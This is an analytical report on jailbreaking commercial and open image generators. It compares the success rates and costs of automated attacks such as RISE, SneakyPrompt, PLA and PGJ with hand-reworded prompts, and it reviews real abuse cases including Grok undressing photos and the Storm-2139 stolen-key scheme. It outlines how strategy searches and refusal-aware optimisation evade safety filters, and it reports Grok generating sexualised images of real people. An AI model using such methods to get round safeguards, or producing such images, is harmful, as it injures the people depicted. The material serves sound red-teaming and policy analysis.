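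SneakyPrompt has a higher success rate than PGJ but still takes more time and queries per success. *JailbreakDiffBench* doesn't time the attacks, but combining its success rates with Peng and colleagues' times gives a rough estimate of about 130 seconds and 25 submissions per success for PGJ, and about 39 minutes and 235 queries for SneakyPrompt. If MPDA never failed, its computing time per success would almost exactly match PGJ's at PGJ's 4.0% success rate.

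All five attacks did much worse in *JailbreakDiffBench* than in most other tests. SneakyPrompt's success rate was 52% in *Reason2Attack*'s comparison but under 8% in this one, and PGJ's fell from 13% to 4%. The filters and the mix of requests also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the testers being independent. *JailbreakDiffBench* doesn't include PromptTune, MPDA, OptJail or *Reason2Attack*. Their high success rates were reported by their own developers and might fall just as far on someone else's prompts and filters.

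## RISE: automated tests of commercial generators in 2026

Researchers have developed most automated attacks on open models, using filters they chose themselves. In September 2026 White Circle, an AI security company, published a study of three commercial generators: OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, and Google's Nano Banana 2. Its attack program, *RISE*, got all three to produce nudity. The 13% figure repeated in news reports is for DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three.

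### Searching for strategies

White Circle defines a strategy as a set of written instructions that a language model follows to turn a scene into prompts. The program tries a strategy on the service, scores the pictures and revises the strategy. After a fixed number of requests, it stops revising, keeps the best strategies and uses them to write prompts for new scenes. People supply only a definition of the forbidden content and a few short scene descriptions.

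A program that repairs one prompt at a time, as SneakyPrompt does, has to start again for each new picture. It also needs some successes to learn from, and strict filters make these rare. White Circle had this problem when it rebuilt an older method, FGPI. With a lenient filter, 1,444 requests to an open generator produced 51 pictures that an automatic judge classified as violations, or about one per 28 requests. With a strict filter, 1,550 requests produced three, or about one per 517, and three examples are far too few to train on.

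A strategy is easier to score than a single prompt because the program can try it on many prompts and scenes. White Circle tested this by running the same search directly on prompts. On the open generator with the strict filter, the automatic judge flagged 0.9% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the search over strategies. Each figure comes from a single run, but the fourfold gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

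The attacking model is a publicly available language model with 32 billion parameters that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. White Circle didn't train it further. Three other open models did nearly as well in its place, at 2.8% to 3.3%, so taking this model off the internet wouldn't stop the attack.

### Judging the pictures

The program sends each prompt three times, and the prompt succeeds if any of the three pictures breaks the nudity rule. During the search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the pictures. White Circle wrote strict criteria for the model and calibrated it against about 1,300 pictures that its own researchers had labelled. Of the three labels they used, only "explicit violation" counted as a success.

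On pictures from DALL·E 3, people agreed with 67% of the judge's flags, and the judge caught 70% of the violations. NudeNet, a detector that many earlier papers used, was equally precise but caught only 8% of the violations. InternVL2, another common choice, caught 79%, but about two-thirds of its flags were false alarms, so an attack that learns from such a judge can learn to produce images that are wrongly flagged.

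*Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* also gives reason to distrust automatic judges. It reports that classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content in a set of 36,000 synthetic images. Some models are unusable as judges because they refuse to assess many images. Out of 582 sexual images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261, and GPT-4.1 refused 242.

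White Circle therefore had people check the flagged pictures before it reported its main nudity results. Violations the judge missed still don't count, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The checkers were members of the team that built the attack. They agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Results on the three services

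For nudity, White Circle allowed 2,500 requests per service for the search and 1,500 for the finished strategies. At three requests per prompt, that is about 830 prompts for the search and 500 for the finished strategies.

| Service | Confirmed during the search | Flagged, finished strategies | Confirmed, finished strategies | Requests per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% | 23 |
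| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% | 32 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 92 |

The last column divides three requests by the confirmed rate. White Circle also tested Leonardo.ai, a smaller service. It was much weaker, with 40% of prompts confirmed during the search alone.

The 13% success rate for DALL·E 3 is the share of prompts that worked at least once in three tries. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) wrongly describes it as the share of attempts that worked. If the tries were independent, about 4.7% of individual requests succeeded. The 13% also isn't the chance of getting one particular picture, because the program concentrates on the strategies that do best and can choose new scenes based on what has worked before. An abuser who wants a specific picture can't change the scene so freely.

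Nudity was one of the harder subjects. The next table gives the rates for four other kinds of content. White Circle estimated most of them by multiplying the judge's flag rate by the share of its flags that people agreed with in a sample.

| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
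| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 looks like the safest of the three on nudity but not on hate or violence. Results for the other categories are less reliable than those for nudity, because people disagreed more about what counted and only one person labelled the sample for hate and suicide on the two newer services. White Circle also had to use a different attacking model for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3.

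In the same study, human reviewers confirmed no successes on DALL·E 3 for the earlier attacks SneakyPrompt and PGJ or for a newer one, MACPrompt. White Circle had first checked that its copies of the attacks worked. On open models, they succeeded 100%, 96% and 92% of the time, respectively, close to their published rates.

RPG-RT, which trains a language model on human-written examples, came closest. By NudeNet's count, it succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts on DALL·E 3, but the calibrated judge found only three violations in 990 requests. When RPG-RT was trained using the calibrated judge, its rate rose to 1.7% of images, or one in 59. By the same judge, *RISE* found a successful prompt every 25 requests during its search. *RISE* was therefore at least twice as efficient, though a comparison with zero would suggest a much larger advantage.

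RPG-RT's prompts were also much less varied than those from *RISE*. Prompts it wrote from the same starting example had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.54 for *RISE* prompts written for the same scene. Its successful prompts mostly repeated pieces of the human-written examples, and it found none when White Circle replaced those examples with simpler ones.

### What a success costs

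White Circle gives its budgets in requests and doesn't give a total in dollars. At a hypothetical 10 cents a picture, the 4,000 requests for one service would cost $400, or less if the service doesn't charge for refusals. Large pictures cost more. Simon Willison, a software developer, paid about 40 cents for a very detailed one from an OpenAI model, and at that price the 4,000 requests would cost $1,600.

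The attacking model ran on four Nvidia H200s, which are expensive data-centre cards. White Circle told reporters that the attack doesn't need the latest infrastructure. That is partly fair, since a model of this size takes up about 64 gigabytes in its usual format and would fit on a single H200. At five seconds a picture, 4,000 requests would take about five and a half hours one after another, and less in parallel. Renting all four cards for five and a half hours would cost about $67 at a hypothetical $3 an hour each, far less than the cost of the pictures.

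The cost per success depends on how many prompts share the search:

requests per success = (2,500/N + 3) / s

N is the number of prompts written with the finished strategies, and s is the share that succeed. The table applies this to the confirmed rates for nudity.

| Prompts that share the search | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 398 | 560 | 1,621 |
| 500 | 60 | 84 | 245 |
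| 5,000 | 26 | 37 | 107 |

Someone who wants only a handful of pictures would spend almost all the money on the search for strategies. Someone who wants hundreds, or who gets the strategies from another person, pays a few dollars per success on DALL·E 3 and about $9 on GPT-Image-2 at 10 cents a request. These figures assume that the strategies keep working and that the company doesn't suspend the account, and both assumptions become less safe as the number of requests grows.

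A tester gets better value than an abuser because every successful prompt is useful to a tester, including those found during the search. Counting all of these, the 4,000 requests produced about 110 successful prompts on DALL·E 3 and 29 on GPT-Image-2, at roughly $4 and $14 each.

### Did the newer models get worse?

White Circle also attacked new image models that OpenAI and Google released after its original tests. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, the success rate was 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, up from 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, and 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, up from 9.5% on Nano Banana 2. The paper reports the same figures for the two older models but doesn't cover the new ones.

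One search per model is weak evidence for a doubling, although the rise in both companies' models strengthens it somewhat. Both rises look too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were sampled. If each OpenAI figure came from 500 independent prompts, the plausible range would be about 2% to 5% for the old model and 6% to 10% for the new one. But prompts from the same few strategies aren't independent, and results can also vary between searches. On White Circle's open test generator, repeated runs of the same attack scored from 3.7% to 5.6%.

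White Circle suggested two explanations, which Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* calls unproven. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including an attacker's, or the companies may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. Comparing how often the old and new services refuse prompts could help distinguish between these explanations. If the new services refuse as many prompts as the old ones but draw more of what the remaining prompts ask for, the generator has become better at following instructions. If the new services refuse fewer prompts, the filters have become weaker.

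Another possible explanation is that White Circle reused strategies from earlier searches, which can give a search a head start on a new target. The new models would then score worse even if they were just as hard to attack from scratch as the old ones.

OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. On prompts written to produce sexual images, the previous system would have shown the user a forbidden picture 2.07% of the time, compared with 1.04% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 0.52% for Sunburst, the larger of the two new models. These percentages are consistent with four, two and one failures on 193 prompts, so the apparent improvement is a difference of only a few pictures, and OpenAI doesn't call it statistically significant.

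The two tests could both be correct, because OpenAI's test used a fixed list of prompts. A company can get better at blocking known attacks and still be easier to beat with a search for new ones. OpenAI also tested its whole ChatGPT system, including the chat model's refusals, whereas White Circle used the API, where that screening may differ.

Neither OpenAI nor Google has offered its own explanation. Watson reports that the companies initially didn't answer when the technology site Ars Technica asked them about the results.

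### Tools that look for many different faults

For a developer about to release a model, a long list of different failures is more useful than proof that someone can break it or a hundred versions of the same failure. Several research programs aim to produce such a list.

ART, which Guanlin Li and colleagues published in 2024, looks for prompts that seem innocent but produce harmful pictures. A vision model examines each picture and guides a language model in writing the next prompt. ART is meant to protect ordinary users from images they didn't ask for. Even very rare failures can matter. At OpenAI's rate of 4 billion images a week, a fault that affected one in a million would produce 4,000 unwanted pictures a week. The developer has to collect a large amount of data and fine-tune ART's models before the first test.

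DREAM, from 2025, trains a language model to write prompts that cause failures and differ from one another. The model learns a distribution of failing prompts, whereas other programs judge each prompt by itself. Once it is trained, the developer can draw as many prompts as needed with little extra effort.

ADVPIE, which Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, needs no training. It pairs a small language model that writes prompts with another that judges the results, and it uses the record of earlier attempts to guide each new one. Like ART, it counts an attempt as a success only if a safe-looking prompt produces an unsafe picture. It also discourages repetition so that it doesn't keep finding the same fault. ADVPIE scored best overall on four open models, ahead of ART and two other programs.

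The targets and judges differ too much across the available tests for a fair ranking by cost. The table converts some of the reported rates into tries per failure.

| Program | Target | Tries per failure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RISE*, finished strategies | DALL·E 3 | 23 requests | People |
| *RISE*, finished strategies | GPT-Image-2 | 92 requests | People |
| DREAM's published prompts | DALL·E 3 | About 125 prompts | Gemini |
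| DREAM's published prompts | GPT-Image-2 | No failures found | Gemini |
| ART | Flux | 2 prompts | Gemma |
| ART | Flux | 3 prompts | LLaVA Guard |
| ART | Flux | 130 prompts | Google SafeSearch |

The three rows for ART describe the same attack on the same generator, Flux. Gemma, a small open model, classified 43.8% of ART's attempts as successful, while SafeSearch, Google's commercial image checker, classified only 0.8% that way. A developer could therefore conclude that Flux fails often or almost never, depending on the checker. ADVPIE's scores also need careful interpretation because Gemma guides its search and is one of the models that grade the results.

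White Circle's test put DREAM at a disadvantage. DREAM's main strength is that it can learn the weaknesses of a particular system, but its published prompts come from an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and White Circle didn't train it on DALL·E 3 or GPT-Image-2. White Circle also tried ART's original models on its open generator behind a strict filter, and they produced nothing that people confirmed as a violation. ART can still be useful to a developer who wants to know what the generator draws with the filter off.

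The variety numbers are even less comparable. *RISE* beats RPG-RT on variety, but White Circle published no variety comparison with ART, DREAM or ADVPIE. All the successes behind *RISE*'s 13% come from at most five strategies, so a company might be able to block many of them with a few changes. A tester who wants a wide range of attacks would have to search again after each fix.

### Whether to publish the tools

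White Circle plans to release the program, its test setup and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. It is withholding the strategies, the finished prompts, the unsafe pictures and the criteria for hate and suicide. Infobae reports that the company wants to let developers repeat the tests and strengthen their safeguards. White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, argues that the companies that build these systems now also test them, publish the results and set the standards, and that governments should require independent tests. White Circle sells AI security and could profit from such a rule, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

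Past work in this field supports releasing code. FGPI's developers reported an 86% success rate on DALL·E 3, but White Circle could find no usable code and had to rebuild the method from the published description. On an open generator, the rebuilt version succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to the kind of judge used in the original study, but on only five according to the calibrated judge. Without the original code, outsiders, including any company trying to fix the fault, cannot tell how much of the 86% came from judging errors and how much White Circle's version failed to reproduce.

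The argument against releasing the program is that an abuser can run it without understanding how it works. White Circle's restrictions help only a little against this. Anyone with the program could search for new strategies with about 2,500 requests, which cost $250 at 10 cents each. That price would deter someone who wants one picture as a joke, but not someone who plans to sell hundreds.

Withholding the strategies gives the companies time to respond. In the paper, White Circle commits to coordinating with the affected companies before publication. Infobae says only that White Circle shared results with some laboratories through mutual contacts. Companies don't always respond quickly to private reports. OpenAI sent the security firm Mindgard an automated reply to a warning in May and did more after the BBC contacted it, according to MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised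 and violent images, researchers find*.

A compromise is to give the complete tool only to people who can show why they need it. SneakyPrompt's test prompts and DREAM's dataset are already available on such terms. Restricted access would let companies and academic testers check the results while keeping out casual abusers, although a restricted file can still leak. It seems the better choice for finished strategies, which are the most useful part to an abuser and go out of date quickly. The case for fully open release is strongest for the judge and its criteria, because releasing them would settle many arguments about success rates without making it much easier to find a prompt.

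### Tests that the law restricts

Testers cannot simply switch these programs to sexual images of children, because each program has to generate the forbidden picture to find out whether an attack worked, and here the picture itself is illegal. In England and Wales, making or possessing a realistic image of this kind is a crime even if a computer produced it, and the traditional law has no general exception for safety testers. United States federal law also covers computer-made images that look like a real child. It offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy or report them, but this does not protect someone running a program that makes thousands.

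The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, wants companies to test new models thoroughly before release. Watson reports that in the first half of 2026 the charity identified 6,310 AI-generated images that were illegal under British law, about 40% more than in all of 2025. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests.

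Even with permission, an automated search wouldn't be easy to run, because every success would produce another illegal image for the tester to secure and destroy, and people would have to look at some of these images to calibrate the judge. Without permission, developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can draw nudity at all. Outsiders have even less evidence. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but its published results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 have no separate row for them.

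## Prompts written by hand compared with optimised ones

An automated attack is only worth using if it does better than a person who rewords the request. Mustafa and colleagues, a team led from the University of Nottingham, tested this in April 2026. They reworded forbidden requests in ordinary language, using five broad approaches and no optimisation, and compared the results with those of six automated attacks.

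Lyu, Liu and colleagues, in *PLA*, describe the strongest of the six. Like SneakyPrompt, PLA needs only black-box access to the target. It trains a small network that steers a language model as it writes the prompt. After each query, CLIP compares the new picture with the text of the forbidden request, and with a reference picture that an unfiltered open model made from that request:

loss = [1 − cos(request, new picture)] + [1 − cos(reference picture, new picture)]

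PLA can't compute gradients through the target, so it estimates them by shifting the network's settings slightly one way, then the other, and comparing the losses. If the target refuses both prompts, the losses are equal and the estimate doesn't show which way to adjust the settings. Lyu and colleagues changed the estimate to handle these refusals, which raised the success rate on Stable Diffusion XL from 58% to 95% in one test. Each estimate takes at least two queries, but their main comparison covers only success rates, not queries or running time.

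### Results on Stable Diffusion

The next table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over three programs that check images for unsafe content. Mustafa and colleagues printed averages that don't match their own columns, so the table also gives the recomputed ones. The letters stand for the five manual approaches.

| Method | ASR-4, as printed | ASR-4, recomputed | ASR-1, recomputed |
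|---|---|---|---|
| PLA | 86.6% | 86.6% | 65.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 77.8% | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.3% | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| Manual A | 71.5% | 71.6% | 52.6% |
| Manual B | 50.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Manual C | 48.1% | 53.0% | 27.3% |
| Manual D | 47.9% | 52.0% | 26.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.5% | 50.5% | 29.8% |
| Manual E | 35.5% | 45.5% | 16.4% |
| SneakyPrompt | 37.9% | 37.9% | 20.2% |
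| QF-Attack | 24.7% | 24.7% | 10.4% |

The printed averages for the five manual approaches are all too low, by up to ten points, while those for the automated attacks are correct. Using the printed averages, only one manual approach beats Ring-A-Bell on ASR-4. Using the corrected averages, four do, and all five beat SneakyPrompt.

The best manual approach came within two points of UnlearnDiffAtk, which needs the model's weights and many minutes of computing per prompt. PLA beat the best manual approach by 15 points. The gap would have been 20 points if Mustafa and colleagues had included the better of PLA's two versions, which scored 91.5% in Lyu and colleagues' test.

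Even a 15-point lead may not justify the cost of PLA's search. With one image per prompt, 100 prompts produce about 66 successes with PLA and 53 with the best manual approach. If these rates held on a service that charged 10 cents an image, and a person spent two minutes on each prompt at $15 an hour, a success by hand would cost about $1.14. PLA would be cheaper only if its search cost less than 65 cents per prompt, which would pay for six queries, or three estimates of the gradient. For someone who doesn't count their own time, the search would have to cost less than three cents per prompt. The two minutes are a guess, because Mustafa and colleagues didn't measure how long their prompts took to write.

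### How fair the comparison is

Mustafa and colleagues' figures for the six automated attacks match, to two decimal places, those Lyu and colleagues had published for 100 nudity prompts. Mustafa and colleagues appear to have copied these figures instead of running the attacks again, although their own prompts covered both nudity and violence. They say in the text that they used Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their table lists 1.5.

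The mix of subjects probably matters little, since in Lyu and colleagues' separate test on violence, MMA-Diffusion scored 78.3% and SneakyPrompt 36.9%, almost the same as for nudity. The choice of prompts could matter much more, because both teams took theirs from I2P, which contains many harmless prompts, but selected them differently.

It's also unclear what the manual prompts had to get past. Both papers describe the three checking programs as filters that an attack must evade, but also use them to measure success. A program can't do both for the same picture, because it would have blocked any picture that it flags as unsafe.

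The programs probably served as judges. *MMA-Diffusion* used the same three programs as judges, with no image filter in place, and Lyu and colleagues' rates for the attack on the same models are within about five points of its own. When *HTS-Attack* tested MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion's filter working, the attack's ASR-4 was only 47.5%.

If so, the test on Stable Diffusion shows that reworded requests produced unsafe pictures, but not that those pictures would have passed an image filter. The test also understates SneakyPrompt's success, because it counts pictures that a filter flags, while SneakyPrompt searches for pictures that a filter won't flag.

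The study has no figure for the original requests either, so it can't show how much the rewording helped. In MMA-Diffusion's test, prompts that people wrote without using any of these approaches scored 61% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, higher than four of the five manual approaches. The two tests used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that rewording may have added little on a model with no image filter.

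### Results on commercial services

Mustafa and colleagues also made 150 attempts with each approach on four commercial systems: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, SpaceXAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. The success rates ranged from 49.3% to 74.0%.

| System | Weakest approach | Strongest approach | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50.0% | 71.3% | 58.7% |
| Sora | 49.3% | 74.0% | 61.4% |
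| Grok | 54.0% | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen | 51.3% | 69.3% | 58.2% |

The approach that did best on Stable Diffusion also did best on all four systems, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. The differences between the systems are too small to rank them, because each rate is based on 150 attempts and has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points.

The study's headline success rate of up to 74.47% is the best approach's ASR-4 on Stable Diffusion according to one of the three checking programs, not a result from this test. A reader of the abstract could easily think it describes a commercial service, where the highest rate happens to be almost the same.

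This part of the study also has errors. Four of the 20 rates are impossible with 150 attempts. For example, a rate of 62.33% would require 93.5 successes. Averaging two judges' verdicts could produce half a success, but the paper doesn't mention doing this. Grok appears in the results but not in the list of systems tested. These errors hardly change the rates, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables carefully.

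### Did the pictures break the rules?

A much bigger doubt is whether the companies forbid the pictures that were counted as successes. Mustafa and colleagues judged the pictures using existing safety checkers and their own inspection, and they acknowledge that this may not match the services' policies. Some of the requests printed in the paper describe pictures that a service might reasonably allow.

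OpenAI's guidance permits some sensitive material in contexts such as history and news, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. Grok's terms of service warn users that some requests may lead to sexual situations or violence, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*. A program that detects nudity or blood doesn't take these policies into account.

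The results also suggest a loose definition of success. The four companies have different rules and filters, yet their average success rates are within about five points of one another. The manual approaches averaged 60% on these companies' systems and only 55% on Stable Diffusion, even with four images per prompt. Newer generators follow instructions better, which could explain some of this, but filters that worked at all should have lowered the commercial rates.

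PLA did much worse on a commercial service. The success rate of its better version fell from 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 45% on DALL·E 3, where six people judged the pictures for 20 nudity prompts. SneakyPrompt's rate fell from 38% to 7%. The best manual approach stayed at about 70% everywhere.

Stricter judging gives far lower rates. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published the same month as the Nottingham study, describes a test with prompts designed to break the company's rules. An automated grader judged each of 3,112 pictures ten times and found that 685 broke the policy. The filters would have caught 658 of these, leaving 27, or 0.9% of all the pictures. White Circle's *RISE*, which learned from thousands of requests, reached rates of 9.5% for nudity and 20.9% for graphic violence on Google's Nano Banana 2.

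People who reword requests may well do better than OpenAI's fixed list of prompts, but they seem unlikely to succeed on Gemini several times as often as a program that adapts to Google's filters. The gap more likely comes from a difference in what counts as forbidden. Mustafa and colleagues could test this by asking people to apply each company's written policy to the pictures, and by sending the original requests to the same systems for comparison.

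The commercial test included no optimised attacks, and Lyu and colleagues' test on DALL·E 3 included no manual approaches. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that, on an open model, a person with a good approach can do nearly as well as most of the programs. How much optimisation adds on a guarded service is still an open question.

### Mindgard's disclosures

In 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security company, obtained pictures from ChatGPT that much more clearly broke OpenAI's rules. They included realistic scenes of sexual violence, which OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC asked about the pictures. However, Mindgard hasn't published a success rate.

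Mindgard had already reported one fault that year, involving sexualised images of real and fictitious people (*OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass*, 2026). It found the fault on 1 January, reported it on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but IBTimes UK reports that the researchers later produced a new example using another method.

In early May, Mindgard found that one simple prompt produced graphic violent and sexual pictures on ChatGPT. It told OpenAI that month and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but minor changes made it work again. After the BBC's enquiries, which became public in June, OpenAI announced further safeguards, but small changes to the prompt got around those too. On 14 July, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reported that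 a follow-up audit had still found the problem.

Mindgard found on 11 June that a related prompt worked on Grok. It reported this to SpaceXAI the next day and again received an automated reply. Its timeline lists no further contact before it published on 14 July. Axios saw a video of the prompt still working for the researchers, but Grok repeatedly refused it in Axios's own tests. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, but without a count of attempts, the success rate is unknown.

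Mindgard sells red teaming, so it benefits from alarming results, though the BBC reviewed examples of the ChatGPT pictures. The prompt gave the researchers little control over what the pictures showed, which makes it less useful to an abuser who wants a particular image. However, Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people.

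The ChatGPT case also shows that a good result on a fixed test guarantees little. OpenAI published its 99.1% rate of safe outputs on 21 April, only weeks before Mindgard's discovery.

### What automation buys

A program's clearest advantage is volume. A person who spends two minutes on each prompt writes 30 an hour, while PGJ, the attack in which a language model rewords each request once, can write about 690. Even at the 4.0% success rate that independent testers measured, PGJ would succeed about 28 times an hour, and the person would have to succeed almost every time to match it. The program can also run all night. But most of its prompts fail, which adds to the fees and gives the service many more chances to notice the attack.

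The evidence that optimised prompts are more varied is weaker. A program can apply one idea to thousands of scenes without producing any new ideas. At most five of *RISE*'s finished strategies succeeded on DALL·E 3, and Mustafa and colleagues also used five approaches. A fair test would measure how similar the manual prompts are to one another, using the score White Circle used for *RISE*.

How quickly an attacker can recover from a fix depends on how good the fix is. Mindgard's researchers needed only minor changes to restore the behaviour on ChatGPT, so a program would have saved them little work. If a fix blocked a whole family of prompts, a person would need a new idea, which they might find in an hour or not at all. *RISE* would need another search of about 2,500 requests, which would take three and a half hours at five seconds a picture. A person submitting one request a minute would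 need about 42 hours to make that many requests.

Mustafa and colleagues argue that a language model could easily automate their approaches, but they didn't test this. The closest evidence on recovery comes from White Circle, whose program again found working prompts when tested on new image models from OpenAI and Google. These models weren't fixes aimed at the attack, so the tests don't show how quickly a program would recover if a company had trained a filter on the program's prompts.

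## How abusive images have been made in practice

In the best-documented cases of abusive AI images since 2024, people wrote the prompts themselves or copied them from others, used a service with weak filters, or ran an open model with no filter. Nobody in these cases is known to have used a program that searches for prompts. One group sold automated access to a commercial image generator, but the court filings don't describe any automatic search for prompts.

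### Shared prompts: the Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post had about 47 million views before X suspended the account. The news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a chat group whose members used a free Microsoft image generator and told one another which wordings got past its filter. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced the pictures further back, to a message board where users treated beating the filters as a game.

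These people tried a wording, saw whether the filter refused it, and changed it, doing by hand roughly what SneakyPrompt does automatically. A group can divide the work. A hundred members who each try ten wordings make 1,000 attempts, which is close to the 1,094 queries that a brute-force search needed per prompt in SneakyPrompt's tests. People also choose their wordings much more sensibly than a random search does. Once one member succeeds, the others can copy the prompt until the company blocks it. Microsoft tightened the generator's safeguards within days of the news reports.

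### Weak filters: Reddit and Grok

In December 2025, WIRED reported that Reddit users were trading advice on how to make Google's and OpenAI's chatbots turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. One user posted a woman's photo and asked for an altered version, which another user supplied. Reddit removed the posts and banned a forum with more than 200,000 followers. WIRED needed only plain English requests in its own tests, so much of the advice may have been unnecessary. The exchanges showed no sign that anyone had used an optimisation program.

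Around the end of that month, X users began replying to photos of women and girls, publicly asking Grok, the site's chatbot, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results directly under the photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok pictures that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and it couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people who hadn't consented.

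Grok's users needed no attack because the service made the images they asked for. The volume was high because the service had many users and no effective filter. One computer running PGJ, the single-rewrite attack, day and night would need about 12 years to make 3 million pictures at the estimated rate of 28 successes an hour.

In January 2026, X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in public replies, then said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

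The Reddit and Grok cases also involve a kind of abuse that attack research mostly doesn't measure. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be within a company's rules on nudity, so a nudity filter will let it through. The picture is abusive because she didn't agree to it, which can't be detected from the pixels. An abuser who wants such a picture may not need to evade any filter, however well the company has defended itself against adversarial prompts.

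### Storm-2139: automated access, hand-written prompts

The documented misuse that comes closest to automation is the scheme alleged in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which was filed in a federal court in Virginia and concerns a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. These are Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its cloud service. A customer's software identifies itself with a key, a long secret string of characters. According to Microsoft's complaint, a group stole keys from several customers and used them to generate thousands of harmful images. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and first sued that December.

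Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group divided its work. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The network sold access together with detailed instructions for producing forbidden content.

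The software automated several parts of this work. It gave users a simple form, so they didn't have to write code, and sent their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key. It tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting the prompts, which the system does by default as a safety measure. It also showed users when the filter had blocked a prompt, and a relay server logged the prompts and whether they were blocked. Microsoft says that these features, together with the stolen access, allowed the group to find ways around its safeguards.

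SneakyPrompt learns from a record of which prompts pass and which fail. The group had such a record, but the complaint describes no program that used it to choose the next prompt, so people presumably read the results and reworded the prompts themselves. Adding an automated search would not have been a large step, because the group could already send requests by program and SneakyPrompt's code had been public since 2023. If the group didn't add one, the most likely reason is that hand-written prompts worked well enough.

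Stolen access lowers the cost of an attack more than a better search would. The customer whose key the group stole pays for the images, so queries are free for the abuser. The customer also bears the risk of suspension. Microsoft monitors how often and how severely a customer's prompts break the rules and emails that customer when it confirms abuse, so the warning goes to the victim of the theft. Someone with a stolen key could run a $250 search like the one in *RISE* at the victim's expense.

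It is hard to tell how many people used the scheme. In an email to Microsoft's lawyers, one member claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was trying to shift the blame to other members. The complaint lists seven users as defendants. Four of them allegedly made abusive pictures of celebrities, while the other three don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Some customers may just have wanted free access to an expensive service.

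Microsoft's response also focused on access. Microsoft used a court order to seize a website central to the scheme, and members then began to blame one another in their channels and in emails to the company's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement.

### Open models as a substitute for attacks

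Someone who runs an open model can make abusive images without a stolen key or a clever prompt. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, measured how easy this has become by studying Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models. It hosts more than 2.9 million models, along with 1.5 million small applications that let people use the models in a web browser without installing anything.

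The researchers asked nine leading image editing models on the platform to undress a person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Each model received the same undisguised request, and seven complied.

One request per model is a small test, and a model that refused once might have complied on a second try. Someone who tried these nine models in random order would need 1.25 attempts on average to find one that complied. By comparison, *RISE* needed between 23 and 92 requests per confirmed success on the three big commercial generators, after its search had finished.

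Few applications built on open models add their own filters. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most popular applications for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the finished output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Those that checked output mostly relied on Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, whose list of forbidden concepts Rando and colleagues had reconstructed in 2022. The audit could have missed filters that run outside the application's code.

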